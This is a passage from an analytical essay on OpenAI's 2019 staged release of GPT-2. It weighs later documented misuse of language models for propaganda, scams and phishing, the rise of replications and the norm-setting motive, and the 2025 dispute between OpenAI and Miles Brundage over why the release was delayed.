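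The falling price limits r, the share of the harm that delay averts in the decision rule. Suppose that open release in February 2019 would have led to misuse spread evenly over five years, after which almost anyone could afford to train such a model. A nine-month delay would then avert 15% of the harm. With the invented figures used earlier (p of 2%, H of 1,000 and C of 3), the delay would break even. If every abuser was willing to use OpenGPT-2 instead, the delay lasted only six months, which lowers r to 10% and makes the delay a mistake on the same figures. For harm by governments able to train their own models, r was close to zero.

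The assumption of an even spread could be wrong in either direction. If people would have been slow to find harmful uses, r was even lower. If most of the harm would have come in the first few months, before readers had learned to distrust fluent text, r was higher.

### Did the four misuses happen?

Clark wrote in a 2024 newsletter that all four misuses OpenAI named had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. Clark also thought they had proved less significant than OpenAI expected, at least so far. Clark cited no cases of misuse, but researchers and AI companies have documented many.

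The most careful study, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), examines fake news on DCWeekly.org. The site posed as an American news outlet until December 2023, when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. The study uses a nearly complete record of the site's articles, which the researchers had downloaded before the exposure. Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied stories almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News, with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators left some of the model's remarks in the articles, including a statement in one article that GPT-3 had generated it.

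Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before it. The researchers excluded the two months just before the switch from the baseline because output had dropped sharply, which would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns and crime even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

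To test whether quality had declined, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They used 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after, and asked people how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

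GPT-3 thus seems to have let the operators publish more without making the articles less convincing, which is close to what OpenAI had feared from cheaper text. But Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing. The AI-written articles also mainly served to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that it could spread a dozen or so invented stories, including the claim, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The study does not show how much the extra articles helped these stories spread.

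Most of the evidence on the other misuses comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. The table gives one case of each misuse from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Misuse named in 2019 | Later case | Model | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Claude | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mostly with little engagement |
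| Impersonation | Scammers, probably in Cambodia, posed as lawyers and an FBI unit (OpenAI) | ChatGPT | Possibly thousands of dollars lost by individual victims |
| Fake or abusive posts | A network posted comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina (OpenAI) | ChatGPT | Typically fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post |
| Spam and phishing | Apparent Russian spies targeted officials in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe (Anthropic) | Claude | Email stolen from at least eight organisations |

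The Argentine case is the kind of faked grassroots support that Zelikman warned about in 2019. In March 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. Anthropic (2025) described an AI-powered bot for romance scams. Clark was therefore right that all four misuses occurred and that people committed them with later systems.

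Whether misuse of language models proved less serious than OpenAI expected depends on the kind of misuse. Most propaganda made with them has found few readers. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories for livestreams, but Anthropic found no evidence that the stories reached a wider audience. Anthropic found the same of most of the propaganda it uncovered, and the material that reached the most people was carried by state broadcasters. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns whose posts drew little or no response. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attempts to use Google's model for influence operations had produced no "breakthrough capabilities". These operations seldom lacked text. When one Russian-linked user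 generated seven tweets from a single prompt, the most popular got over 150,000 views and the least popular got 57, largely because different accounts posted them.

Fraud, phishing and targeted impersonation can do serious harm without a large audience. One Cambodian network used a chatbot and human scammers to pose as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. The scammers' own messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. In another operation, people cloned an activist's account and used it to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran. Before these cases, Clark judged that the misuses had been less significant than expected. That judgment fits propaganda well but now looks too optimistic about fraud, phishing and targeted impersonation.

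Even so, these harms are weak evidence in favour of holding back GPT-2, because they relied on abilities it lacked. The scammers who posed as lawyers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their victims. The Russian group had automated much of its work with Claude, including registering web domains, sending phishing emails and rebuilding its malware whenever security software detected it. GPT-2 could not hold a reliable conversation or run such an operation.

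Clark's claim about timing is harder to test. OpenAI began publishing its threat reports only in early 2024, so the oldest documented cases may simply date from when companies started looking. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel rather than typical. The reports can therefore establish that a misuse happened, but they are weak evidence of when that kind of misuse began or how common it is.

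### Would anyone have used GPT-2?

The full release of GPT-2 in November 2019 provides a partial test, because anyone could then use the model without restriction. DC Weekly launched in its current form 19 months later, in June 2021. Its operators wanted a steady supply of plausible articles and could have used GPT-2 for free, but they copied other people's articles for more than two years and took up AI only when a model could rewrite a story as instructed. Perhaps they never considered GPT-2, but their behaviour is what one would expect if it was not good enough for the job. It could continue an article but tended to wander off the subject, and copying was quicker and produced better prose.

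Clark's explanation is that OpenAI had imagined the wrong kind of abuser. Its staff had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Most people who wanted to misuse a language model had to wait for something as easy to use as ChatGPT. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment for each misuse it predicted. For example, it had evidence about how readers responded to synthetic news but none about impersonation.

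Solaiman and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2019. Programmers had already built and shared tools that let GPT-2 post on Reddit and the chat service Discord, where many malicious groups organise. The OpenAI team judged that turning such tools into a working malicious product would be slow. They thought a public service for generating text in bulk would be a substantial threat because it would help people with no technical skill. They could not predict when one would appear. OpenAI later offered such a service itself, with monitoring for abuse.

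Skilled abusers were less dependent on any one developer's model. In October 2025, for example, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. According to the user's reports, the wider programme had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. Withholding GPT-2 in 2019 was least likely to delay organisations like this.

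### Did secrecy provoke more replications?

Clark also suspects that the delay backfired, leading to more replications than if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, because withholding the model departed from a norm and made other developers keen to correct for it. Clark's examples are OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, a language model from the software company Salesforce.

OpenGPT-2 fits the theory best. Its full title ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", and its makers argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult. They also wanted to give other researchers a model to build on, which OpenAI could have provided by releasing its own.

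Grover and CTRL are harder to explain as protests against withholding. Grover's developers initially withheld its largest versions. Salesforce published CTRL with an analysis of its possible effects on society, and made the decision using a review process that had grown out of discussions with OpenAI and others. Researchers also replicate models that have been openly released. Google had released BERT in full, but Facebook researchers retrained it in 2019 to see how much they could improve it. The result was RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI based its detector.

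Even if Clark is right about the number of replications, it does not follow that the delay increased harm. Open release would have given everyone the original model in February, so no one got the technology sooner from a copy published in August. The reaction to the delay could have increased harm only through later models, for instance by teaching more people to train them or by making developers more determined to publish, and Clark offers no evidence of either.

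Clark was well placed to judge, since OpenAI talked to many of the groups involved, but he was voicing a suspicion five years later. A proper test would start with each project's start date, to see which were already under way before 14 February 2019. It would also need messages or plans from the time that reveal the developers' motives, and a comparison with similar models that were openly released. Interviews alone would be less reliable, because by 2024 developers had good reason to remember themselves as defenders of openness.

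### What nobody could see

Some misuse of GPT-2 may have gone unnoticed, such as spam or short comments produced by a criminal group or a state agency. OpenAI could not see how people used downloaded copies, and companies' threat reports mostly cover their own services. Because GPT-2 merely continued whatever text it received, it was also much less likely than later models to leave clues for investigators. GPT-3's comments on its instructions, for example, exposed DC Weekly's use of the model.

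Any harm the delay prevented would be just as hard to detect. Someone who wanted the full model in February 2019 but had lost interest by November would have left no trace. OpenAI's search of public forums is only weak evidence that such people were rare, because capable abusers had good reason to avoid those forums.

It is also unclear whether nine months of research on detection helped anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its best detector would also help people evade it.

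Later investigators often found their leads without detectors. Anthropic uncovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that tracks the mercenary company Wagner. OpenAI began one of its investigations after a lead from Meta. The Clemson researchers matched DC Weekly's rewritten stories to the originals partly by their pictures. These cases support OpenAI's conclusion in 2019 that detectors would have to be combined with other kinds of evidence. A social media company facing thousands of anonymous comments might still have found a detector useful. Showing that the delay prevented harm in this way would require evidence that a platform used the detection research to remove abusive accounts it would otherwise have missed, and that the research would have come later if OpenAI had released GPT-2 at once.

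## Did GPT-2 succeed as an attempt to set a norm?

If OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly to rehearse for more dangerous models, the delay did not necessarily fail just because it prevented little harm. In the announcement, OpenAI quoted its 2018 charter, in which it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It said GPT-2 might be an early case of those concerns, which it expected to grow.

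Miles Brundage described the aim more directly in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview recorded on the day of the announcement. Other labs had kept results to themselves before, but Brundage said OpenAI was doing something new by giving misuse as its reason and explaining the decision publicly, to establish this "as an explicit norm at AI Labs".

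The fullest account of the thinking inside OpenAI comes from Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021. The dissertation quotes a senior OpenAI employee, under the pseudonym Cameron, who called withholding GPT-2 partly "a symbolic thing". Cameron thought AI labs had to start changing their publication norms while this still seemed like "a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. OpenAI also wanted to move first. In January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned long, realistic articles as a possible use of their new language model design, and Cameron expected Google to release its work in the usual way.

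The case for a rehearsal requires only that later models be more dangerous and that researchers take years to change their habits. It doesn't depend on sudden jumps in ability, although OpenAI has since attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an expectation of them. Brundage said in the same interview that the evidence increasingly pointed to gradual progress.

Even as a rehearsal, GPT-2's release can be judged by whether other developers adopted the practice, whether the practice lasted, and how much credibility OpenAI lost. The answers depend on whether the practice is defined narrowly, as staged release, or broadly, as considering misuse before publishing anything and explaining the decision in public.

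### Who followed OpenAI?

Several developers with similar models had to decide what to do with them in 2019.

| Developer | Withheld | Published | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its large version of GPT-2 | A chatbot demonstration | To stay in line with OpenAI |
| Grover team | The largest text generators, until September | Training code, smaller generators and all the detectors | To avoid offending researchers who thought them dangerous |
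| AI21 Labs | Larger versions of its text generator | A version with 345 million parameters | Respect for colleagues who were worried |
| NVIDIA | The weights of its 8.3-billion-parameter model | Training code | To avoid bad publicity, according to Cameron |
| Brown University students | Nothing | OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters | To show that replication was easy and give researchers a model |
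| Salesforce | Nothing | CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters | To let others check the work and study defences |

Hugging Face is the best evidence that OpenAI had some influence, because the company was publicly committed to open-source AI. One employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from it, and that Hugging Face expected OpenAI to release its own soon. The Israeli company AI21 said publicly that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but it still followed OpenAI's schedule.

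Both companies could cooperate without sharing OpenAI's view of the danger. That is encouraging, because a norm is most useful when people follow it despite disagreeing about a particular case. But waiting a few months as a courtesy is easy, so their cooperation is little evidence of what they would have done if waiting had meant giving up a product.

The Grover team's cooperation was more limited. Rowan Zellers, its lead researcher, thought the greatest danger was *not* letting researchers study such models. Zellers held back the largest version to avoid "rub[bing] people the wrong way", but sent it to researchers who asked by email, vetting them with little more than a web search for their names. The team also published the kind of training code that OpenAI had withheld, and released its largest model two months before OpenAI did.

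Connor Leahy, the student in Munich who decided not to publish a copy of GPT-2, heard both rationales, and the norm-setting one persuaded him after the harm-prevention one had not. Jack Clark first explained to him how people might misuse the model, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the harms more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself probably wasn't very dangerous, but that AI developers needed to get used to letting one another take their time. Leahy changed his mind immediately, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. He already admired the institute and shared its concerns, however, which may have made him more receptive to the argument.

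Large companies also held models back. Facebook and Harvard researchers kept a 1.4-billion-parameter model private in 2019, and Microsoft did the same with a 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to the concerns about text generation that OpenAI had raised. Cameron knew people at other labs but also had reason to overestimate OpenAI's influence, and Shevlane could not interview the developers. The companies withheld their models quietly, without the public explanation that Brundage had presented as half of what was new.

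Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". Several groups waited for OpenAI, but one team willing to publish a full-size model was enough to end the delay for everyone.

### Why researchers accepted or resisted it

Companies found it easier than universities to follow OpenAI's example because they had much more control over what their researchers published. They reviewed papers before publication and could block them. They also employed policy staff, lawyers and public relations teams, who had reason to worry about a risky release. Shevlane notes that universities normally produce more than half of the papers at major conferences. One large machine-learning conference in 2020 accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. A practice that relied on all these organisations cooperating would have been fragile even if most had approved of it.

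Researchers also had trouble seeing what made GPT-2 special. AI usually advances through many small improvements, so there is seldom an obvious point to stop publishing. On one standard test of text prediction, GPT-2 beat the previous best score by only 0.8, and a researcher joked on Twitter that this must be what made it dangerous. A new ability can bring scientific credit as well as risk, so many researchers took OpenAI's warning as a boast. Some feared that excitement about AI would end in disappointment and a loss of funding.

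Others objected to the role OpenAI had given researchers. Several of Shevlane's interviewees thought that scientists should produce knowledge and that governments should deal with its misuse. A researcher at an American university told Shevlane that stopping harmful use was a policy problem, which the research community could not solve. Others thought that letting many researchers experiment with a model was the way to learn whether it was dangerous. One doctoral student who took this view admitted that by the time researchers have confirmed that a published model is dangerous, it is too late to withhold it.

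OpenAI's restrictions also gave researchers a practical reason to build their own models. Before starting on Grover, Zellers and colleagues had asked for access to GPT-2 through OpenAI's partnership programme. OpenAI offered them only a restricted demonstration of one of the smaller versions, which was not enough for their research. They began building Grover in April 2019 and finished in late May. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. These accounts support Clark's later suspicion that withholding the model led to more replications, although researchers often built them because they needed something to study, rather than to protest.

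Commercial competition also helped the replicators. Google's cloud service supported Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce. The Brown project used about $500,000 worth of computing over ten training runs, most of which the students considered wasted. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers showing how easily its chips could train large models. Google's team asked the students to release their model quietly. Persuading research labs to hold back was not enough, because a company selling computing could profit from helping others publish.

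### The Partnership on AI's attempt at common rules

OpenAI also sought help from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies, universities and civil society groups. In March 2019 the two organizations held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss whether corporate labs should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests disagreed. One, who had recently designed a major lab's review process, left keen to explore adding such a check, but Shevlane does not report whether the lab added it.

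In June the Partnership and OpenAI began a joint project to develop questions for researchers to ask themselves before publishing, such as why they might regret the publication a year later and how it might have changed society in 20 years. Researchers could consider these questions without agreeing on whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

Salesforce used the questions before it released CTRL, and wrote in its paper that consulting the Partnership had broadened the range of people involved in the decision. Shevlane found the consultation narrower than this suggested, because Salesforce had consulted the Partnership's staff but not its member organisations. The staff did not recommend releasing the model, and they asked Salesforce to make clearer in its draft whom it had consulted. Salesforce had the staff sign nondisclosure agreements and kept its answers to the questions confidential.

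Salesforce adopted the norm in the broad sense, because it considered misuse and published some of its reasons. A review can reasonably end in full release, as OpenAI's did two months later. But Salesforce kept its answers to the review questions secret, so outsiders could not tell whether the questions had influenced its decision.

AI conferences tried something similar. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. Shevlane found that reviewers rarely wanted to reject a paper on ethical grounds, so they mostly asked for changes to its wording. The request encouraged researchers to think about harm but did little to control the spread of dangerous abilities.

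### From staged release to the API

In August 2019 Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been "particularly useful in this case", because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate. Huyen thought staged release might still set a precedent by showing later developers an alternative to immediate release.

OpenAI itself changed its approach with its next major language model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It published a paper about the model in May 2020 and in June offered access through an API, its first commercial product. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and gradually gave more users access, with no plan to release the weights in stages as it had with GPT-2.

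The API solved two problems that had weakened the GPT-2 release. Outside researchers could experiment with the model without receiving a copy that might leak. OpenAI could also check customers' plans before letting them build on the model, and act against misuse afterwards. Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described the API as dealing with "unfinished business from GPT-2". But the API limited research, because users could study the model's behaviour but not freely examine its internal workings.

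GPT-3's size also gave OpenAI more time. Training it took over 100 times as much computing as GPT-2 and required engineers who could spread the work across many machines. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published the weights of an equivalent model. The closest attempt Shevlane describes came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group, whose largest model was about a ninth of the size. Leahy, one of the group's leaders, had kept his copy of GPT-2 private to support a norm of caution, but he now believed that researchers needed an open version of GPT-3 to learn how to make later models safe.

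OpenAI also became less public about its caution. It delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and published it without a blog post. Cameron said the aim was "a really big, dull paper" that would not draw attention to the model's abilities. The model became famous anyway in July, when early customers shared examples of its output. OpenAI still controlled access, but it had abandoned the publicity that was meant to teach other labs to do the same.

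Staged release continued for a while. OpenAI used it again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and learned from the early versions that people could use CLIP to steer image generators. But the online forum post *Staged release* notes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2.

Most leading developers settled instead on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) concludes that gradual release "didn't catch on" and was replaced by testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, published safety reports and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Meanwhile, Meta and others published their models' weights. By 2024 OpenAI was defending both approaches, provided that developers of the most capable models first checked them for catastrophic risks.

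The narrow practice therefore largely died out, but considering misuse before release became common. Huyen was right that developers would come to see alternatives to immediate release, although most did not choose the one OpenAI had demonstrated.

### How much of this was commerce?

OpenAI said from the start that selling access to the API would help pay for its research, and that an API "feels inherently safer" than publishing a model it could not withdraw. Cameron recalled that the API began in early 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, and that staff soon saw it could become a product. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and OpenAI wanted to show that it could make money.

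The best way to separate the two influences is to look for cases where they conflicted. Hugging Face's 2019 decision is one, because its support for open source gave it a reason to publish. NVIDIA's decision is less clear. The company sells the chips people use to train models, so it had good reason to publish its training code, and did, but it had less to gain from releasing the weights.

After 2020 such cases are harder to find. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, even if it has never worried about misuse. Cohere and AI21 soon copied OpenAI's API and adopted similar usage rules. They may have been following a norm, but OpenAI had also shown them a way to make money. Companies that expected to benefit from wide use of their models had reasons to publish the weights. According to OpenAI, these included building a brand, recruiting staff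 and attracting outside developers.

Companies moved to APIs mostly for commercial reasons. They had sold access to AI systems this way before GPT-2, and they were unlikely to give away a model that cost millions of dollars to train. GPT-2 probably had more influence on the conditions that OpenAI attached to access, since the people who had worried about misuse in 2019 helped to shape them. But a company worried about its reputation might have written similar rules anyway.

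### Can a rehearsal excuse any false alarm?

The argument that withholding GPT-2 was a useful rehearsal is suspiciously convenient. If the model had proved dangerous, OpenAI would have been right to withhold it, and because it proved fairly harmless, it was a safe model to practise on. Any developer who raises a false alarm could make the same argument. Practising on a harmless model may also teach people to ignore later warnings, in which case the rehearsal would do more harm than good.

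OpenAI did lose some credibility. *The hacker learns to trust*, a forum post that surveyed reactions to OpenAI's announcement, reported that the dominant response in the news and on Twitter was to call the announcement a publicity stunt, though it cautioned that both tend to amplify anger. The post shows that many people distrusted OpenAI's motives, but not how many had trusted the company before or whether they later dismissed a more serious warning.

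Some of this was foreseeable. OpenAI was challenging a norm of openness that early leaders in machine learning had deliberately created, according to the security policy think tank CNAS (2019). Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had expected a bad reaction. Clark compared the press strategy to a lawnmower company advertising its mower's oil leak. He hoped that journalists, who thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, would help start a better discussion.

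OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its norm-setting rationale before it was clear whether the harm would appear. It wrote about publication norms in the original announcement, and Brundage stated the aim the same day. A developer that describes its caution as a rehearsal only after its warning has proved wrong deserves much less credit.

This answers the charge of making excuses, but not the worry that people would ignore later warnings. Fire drills don't usually teach people to ignore alarms, because the organisers say they are drills. OpenAI presented its caution as both practice and a response to a possible danger, and the press reported mainly the danger. Leahy changed his mind and cooperated after hearing that GPT-2 itself was not the main concern, which suggests that a more candid appeal might have worked with some researchers. But such an appeal would probably have made duller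 news and persuaded fewer people who did not already worry about advanced AI.

*GPT2, Five Years On* (Burget, 2024) quotes a broader policy lesson that Clark later drew, that it is better to promote a few ideas that are "robustly good in all futures" than to bet confidently on one future. Checking a model for dangerous uses before release fits that advice, since it is useful whether or not the model proves dangerous. Withholding weights for months is a bigger bet, because the delay is wasted if the danger never comes or if others publish first.

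OpenAI called its decision an experiment but did not say in its announcement what would count as failure. The attempt would clearly have failed if every other developer with a similar model had published it at once, but that did not happen. It would also have failed if OpenAI had returned to immediate, full publication with GPT-3. OpenAI did not do so, though its commercial interests make this weak evidence that the norm had lasted.

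A harder test of the norm is whether developers hold back when doing so is against their interests. Hugging Face did this in 2019, though the sacrifice was small. The spread of APIs after 2020 doesn't show whether the norm held, because keeping the weights private had become profitable. GPT-2 would also have failed as a rehearsal if developers had later released a much more dangerous model without hesitation, or if the public had dismissed a well-supported warning because of GPT-2. Nobody could judge that in 2019, and the clearest opportunity to do so came only in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

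## Was the GPT-2 decision reasonable given what was known in 2019?

In March 2025 OpenAI published an explanation of its caution over GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a former employee who helped write the 2019 announcement, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. Jack Clark, who also helped write the announcement, had criticised the decision in 2024 for different reasons. OpenAI and Brundage disagree mainly about the motives for the delay, which affect the standard for judging it.

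### OpenAI's explanation in 2025

OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to its earlier expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in a sudden leap. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A developer who expects such a leap cannot learn much about the dangerous system from the weak ones before it, and can only use them for practice.

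OpenAI now expects AI progress to be gradual. If it is, developers can learn about the next system by releasing the current one, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI concluded that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", so withholding a model carries its own safety risk. It called the launch of ChatGPT a Rorschach test because people who expected a sudden leap saw a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

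This argument works only if lessons from one model carry over to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. OpenAI conceded in the same post that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". Wide access may also do little to improve defences. One academic researcher told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons, and expected the same of AI in general.

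### Brundage's reply

Brundage praised most of OpenAI's post but objected to the passage on GPT-2. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply. Brundage said that no part of the decision had rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time.

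He also thought the passage treated worries as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and he feared what that burden of proof would mean for more advanced systems. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Both sides have a stake in the question. Brundage was defending a decision he had helped to make. OpenAI sells access to its models, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from deployment fits the company's commercial strategy well.

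### What people at OpenAI wrote and said in 2019

The 2019 evidence favours Brundage on the question of a leap. In its announcement, OpenAI discussed malicious use and publication norms but did not mention AGI, and its expectation that safety concerns would "grow over time" suggests gradual change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same day, Brundage called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI risks "super overblown". He blamed it partly on overconfidence that AI would not matter much until it suddenly mattered a great deal, and admitted that he had once helped spread it. He therefore already held the gradual view in 2019 and did not adopt it later to defend the decision.

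Some AI researchers had also worried about misuse before GPT-2, separately from any worry about AGI. In 2016 Ian Goodfellow wrote that malicious use by people was the most important issue in AI safety, and that it was "dangerously limited" to focus on whether a superintelligent system would have the right goals. Brundage was the lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their findings. The day after the GPT-2 announcement, Howard pointed out that Brundage had been heavily involved in the decision. The report gave its readers a reason to hold back GPT-2 whether or not AGI was going to arrive suddenly.

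OpenAI's 2025 account is right that practice was part of the motive. *The hacker learns to trust* singled out the sentence about publication norms as the key line of the announcement, and the senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron described the decision as partly symbolic. But Cameron wanted to practise early because progress was rapid and would "continue to get more rapid", and progress can accelerate without a leap. Other people at OpenAI may have expected a leap, and their messages from the time could show whether that expectation influenced them.

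OpenAI seems to have softened its account after publishing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the company called its earlier caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of its systems. The current version uses "outsized" instead and adds that OpenAI "initially" did not release GPT-2. "Disproportionate" comes closer to admitting a mistake than "outsized", which could describe a deliberate exercise.

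Brundage's claim that the release was incremental is true of the nine months as a whole but not of the original plan. MIT Technology Review described the staged release OpenAI announced in May as a revised stance. From May onwards, the release closely resembled iterative deployment, since OpenAI said it wanted to evaluate the effects of each stage before moving to the next. The main difference is that OpenAI had already built the full model and was using weaker versions to learn about it, whereas it now releases its current model to learn about one it has yet to build.

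His claim about security experts is harder to check, because he does not name any in the quoted remarks. OpenAI did consult outsiders, and in its announcement it thanked 11 people for comments on drafts, including Ryan Calo, who publicly defended the decision, and Sam Bowman, who criticised it. Experts' gratitude is some evidence that the caution looked sensible to informed people in 2019, though not to all of them.

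### How much did OpenAI know?

Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI's staff experimented with GPT-2 throughout its development in 2018. When Cameron asked people whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text", most were confused, and so was Cameron. Some advised against releasing the model before the US midterm elections that November. Another employee also mentioned the political background, including misinformation on Facebook during the 2016 and 2018 elections.

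The worry grew as the model improved during training. Around December or January, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good it had become. Colleagues became much more alarmed after Cameron posted samples on the company's internal chat, noting how many attempts each had taken so that nobody would think they were hand-picked.

These samples were good evidence that GPT-2 could write better than earlier models, but poor evidence that anyone would misuse it or that it would change readers' minds. OpenAI's staff knew they lacked evidence about misuse and persuasion. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague on the policy team "successfully freaked me out", Cameron said, by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

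### Clark's criticism of his own forecast

Clark's main complaint in 2024 was that OpenAI had run too few experiments, making it harder for other people to trust or even understand its reasoning.

Clark argued more generally that people who understand a technology can often foresee what it will make possible, but have a poor record of predicting when a harm will arrive, on what scale and how severely. He compared them to traders who are right about where a price will end up but go bankrupt waiting for it to get there. He also warned that people in an AI lab tend to judge what strangers will do with a model by what they and their colleagues could do with it, as OpenAI did when it imagined abusers as capable as its own staff.

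Only some of these faults count against the decision given what was known at the time. OpenAI can be faulted for not testing before February 2019 whether GPT-2 helped people impersonate others, and for not asking how many potential abusers had the skill to run the model, because it could have done both. Nobody in 2019 had much basis for predicting exactly when a harm would occur, so getting the date wrong is not a fair criticism, but OpenAI should have treated its sense of urgency as a guess.

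An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin said that AI researchers could help with questions about detecting synthetic text, but that nobody in their field had "a clue" how people might use a model to topple governments in East Africa. OpenAI therefore talked to disinformation experts outside the company. This partly addresses Clark's point about narrow perspectives, though expert opinion was no substitute for the missing experiments.

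Clark used these lessons mainly to argue against some proposals for regulating AI, such as requiring a licence to develop it. He feared that governments would never give back powers they had gained because of an imagined future. This argument is weaker against GPT-2's delay, because a company imposed it on itself and could end it whenever it chose. Clark still endorsed the announcement's call for governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society, and he accepted that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected.

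### Why would the decision have been a mistake?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that people who remember only that OpenAI "looked silly", and not exactly why its decision was a mistake, will learn the wrong lesson. Because AI is improving exponentially, he wrote, developers who wait to see the effects before acting will act too late.

The lesson for developers depends on what mistake, if any, OpenAI made. If it overestimated how useful GPT-2 would be to abusers, developers should test how useful a model is to them before warning about it. If it underestimated how quickly others could copy the model, developers should delay only models that are hard to copy. If it was practising for a leap that was never going to happen, they should learn from deployment instead. If the risk was real but small and did not materialise, the decision was sound and developers have no reason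 to change anything.

Mowshowitz thought the concerns look silly only in hindsight. In 2019, critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full weights immediately, although the model was a clear jump in ability and nobody knew what its effects would be. The effects turned out to be minor, but he thought the purpose of iterative deployment was to find that out "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", and he wrote that this was exactly what had happened.

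That is too generous to the GPT-2 release, because OpenAI could stop before publishing the next version but could not switch off versions that people had already downloaded. It could cut off access only from 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API. Mowshowitz himself distinguishes between open and closed iterative deployment. The difference matters because a developer that keeps the weights has better options if something goes wrong, so it can reasonably release a model sooner. He also thought iterative deployment was worthwhile only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop.

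### What each side would have to believe

Under the rule, holding back is justified only if the expected harm that delay averts, p × H × r, exceeds the losses it causes, C. In its May 2019 update, OpenAI listed considerations that correspond roughly to these terms. Evidence of misuse and the model's ease of use bear on p, the chance of serious misuse. The likely timing of replication bears on r, the share of harm averted, and demand for beneficial uses bears on C. OpenAI did not quantify any of these considerations and said it remained uncertain about some.

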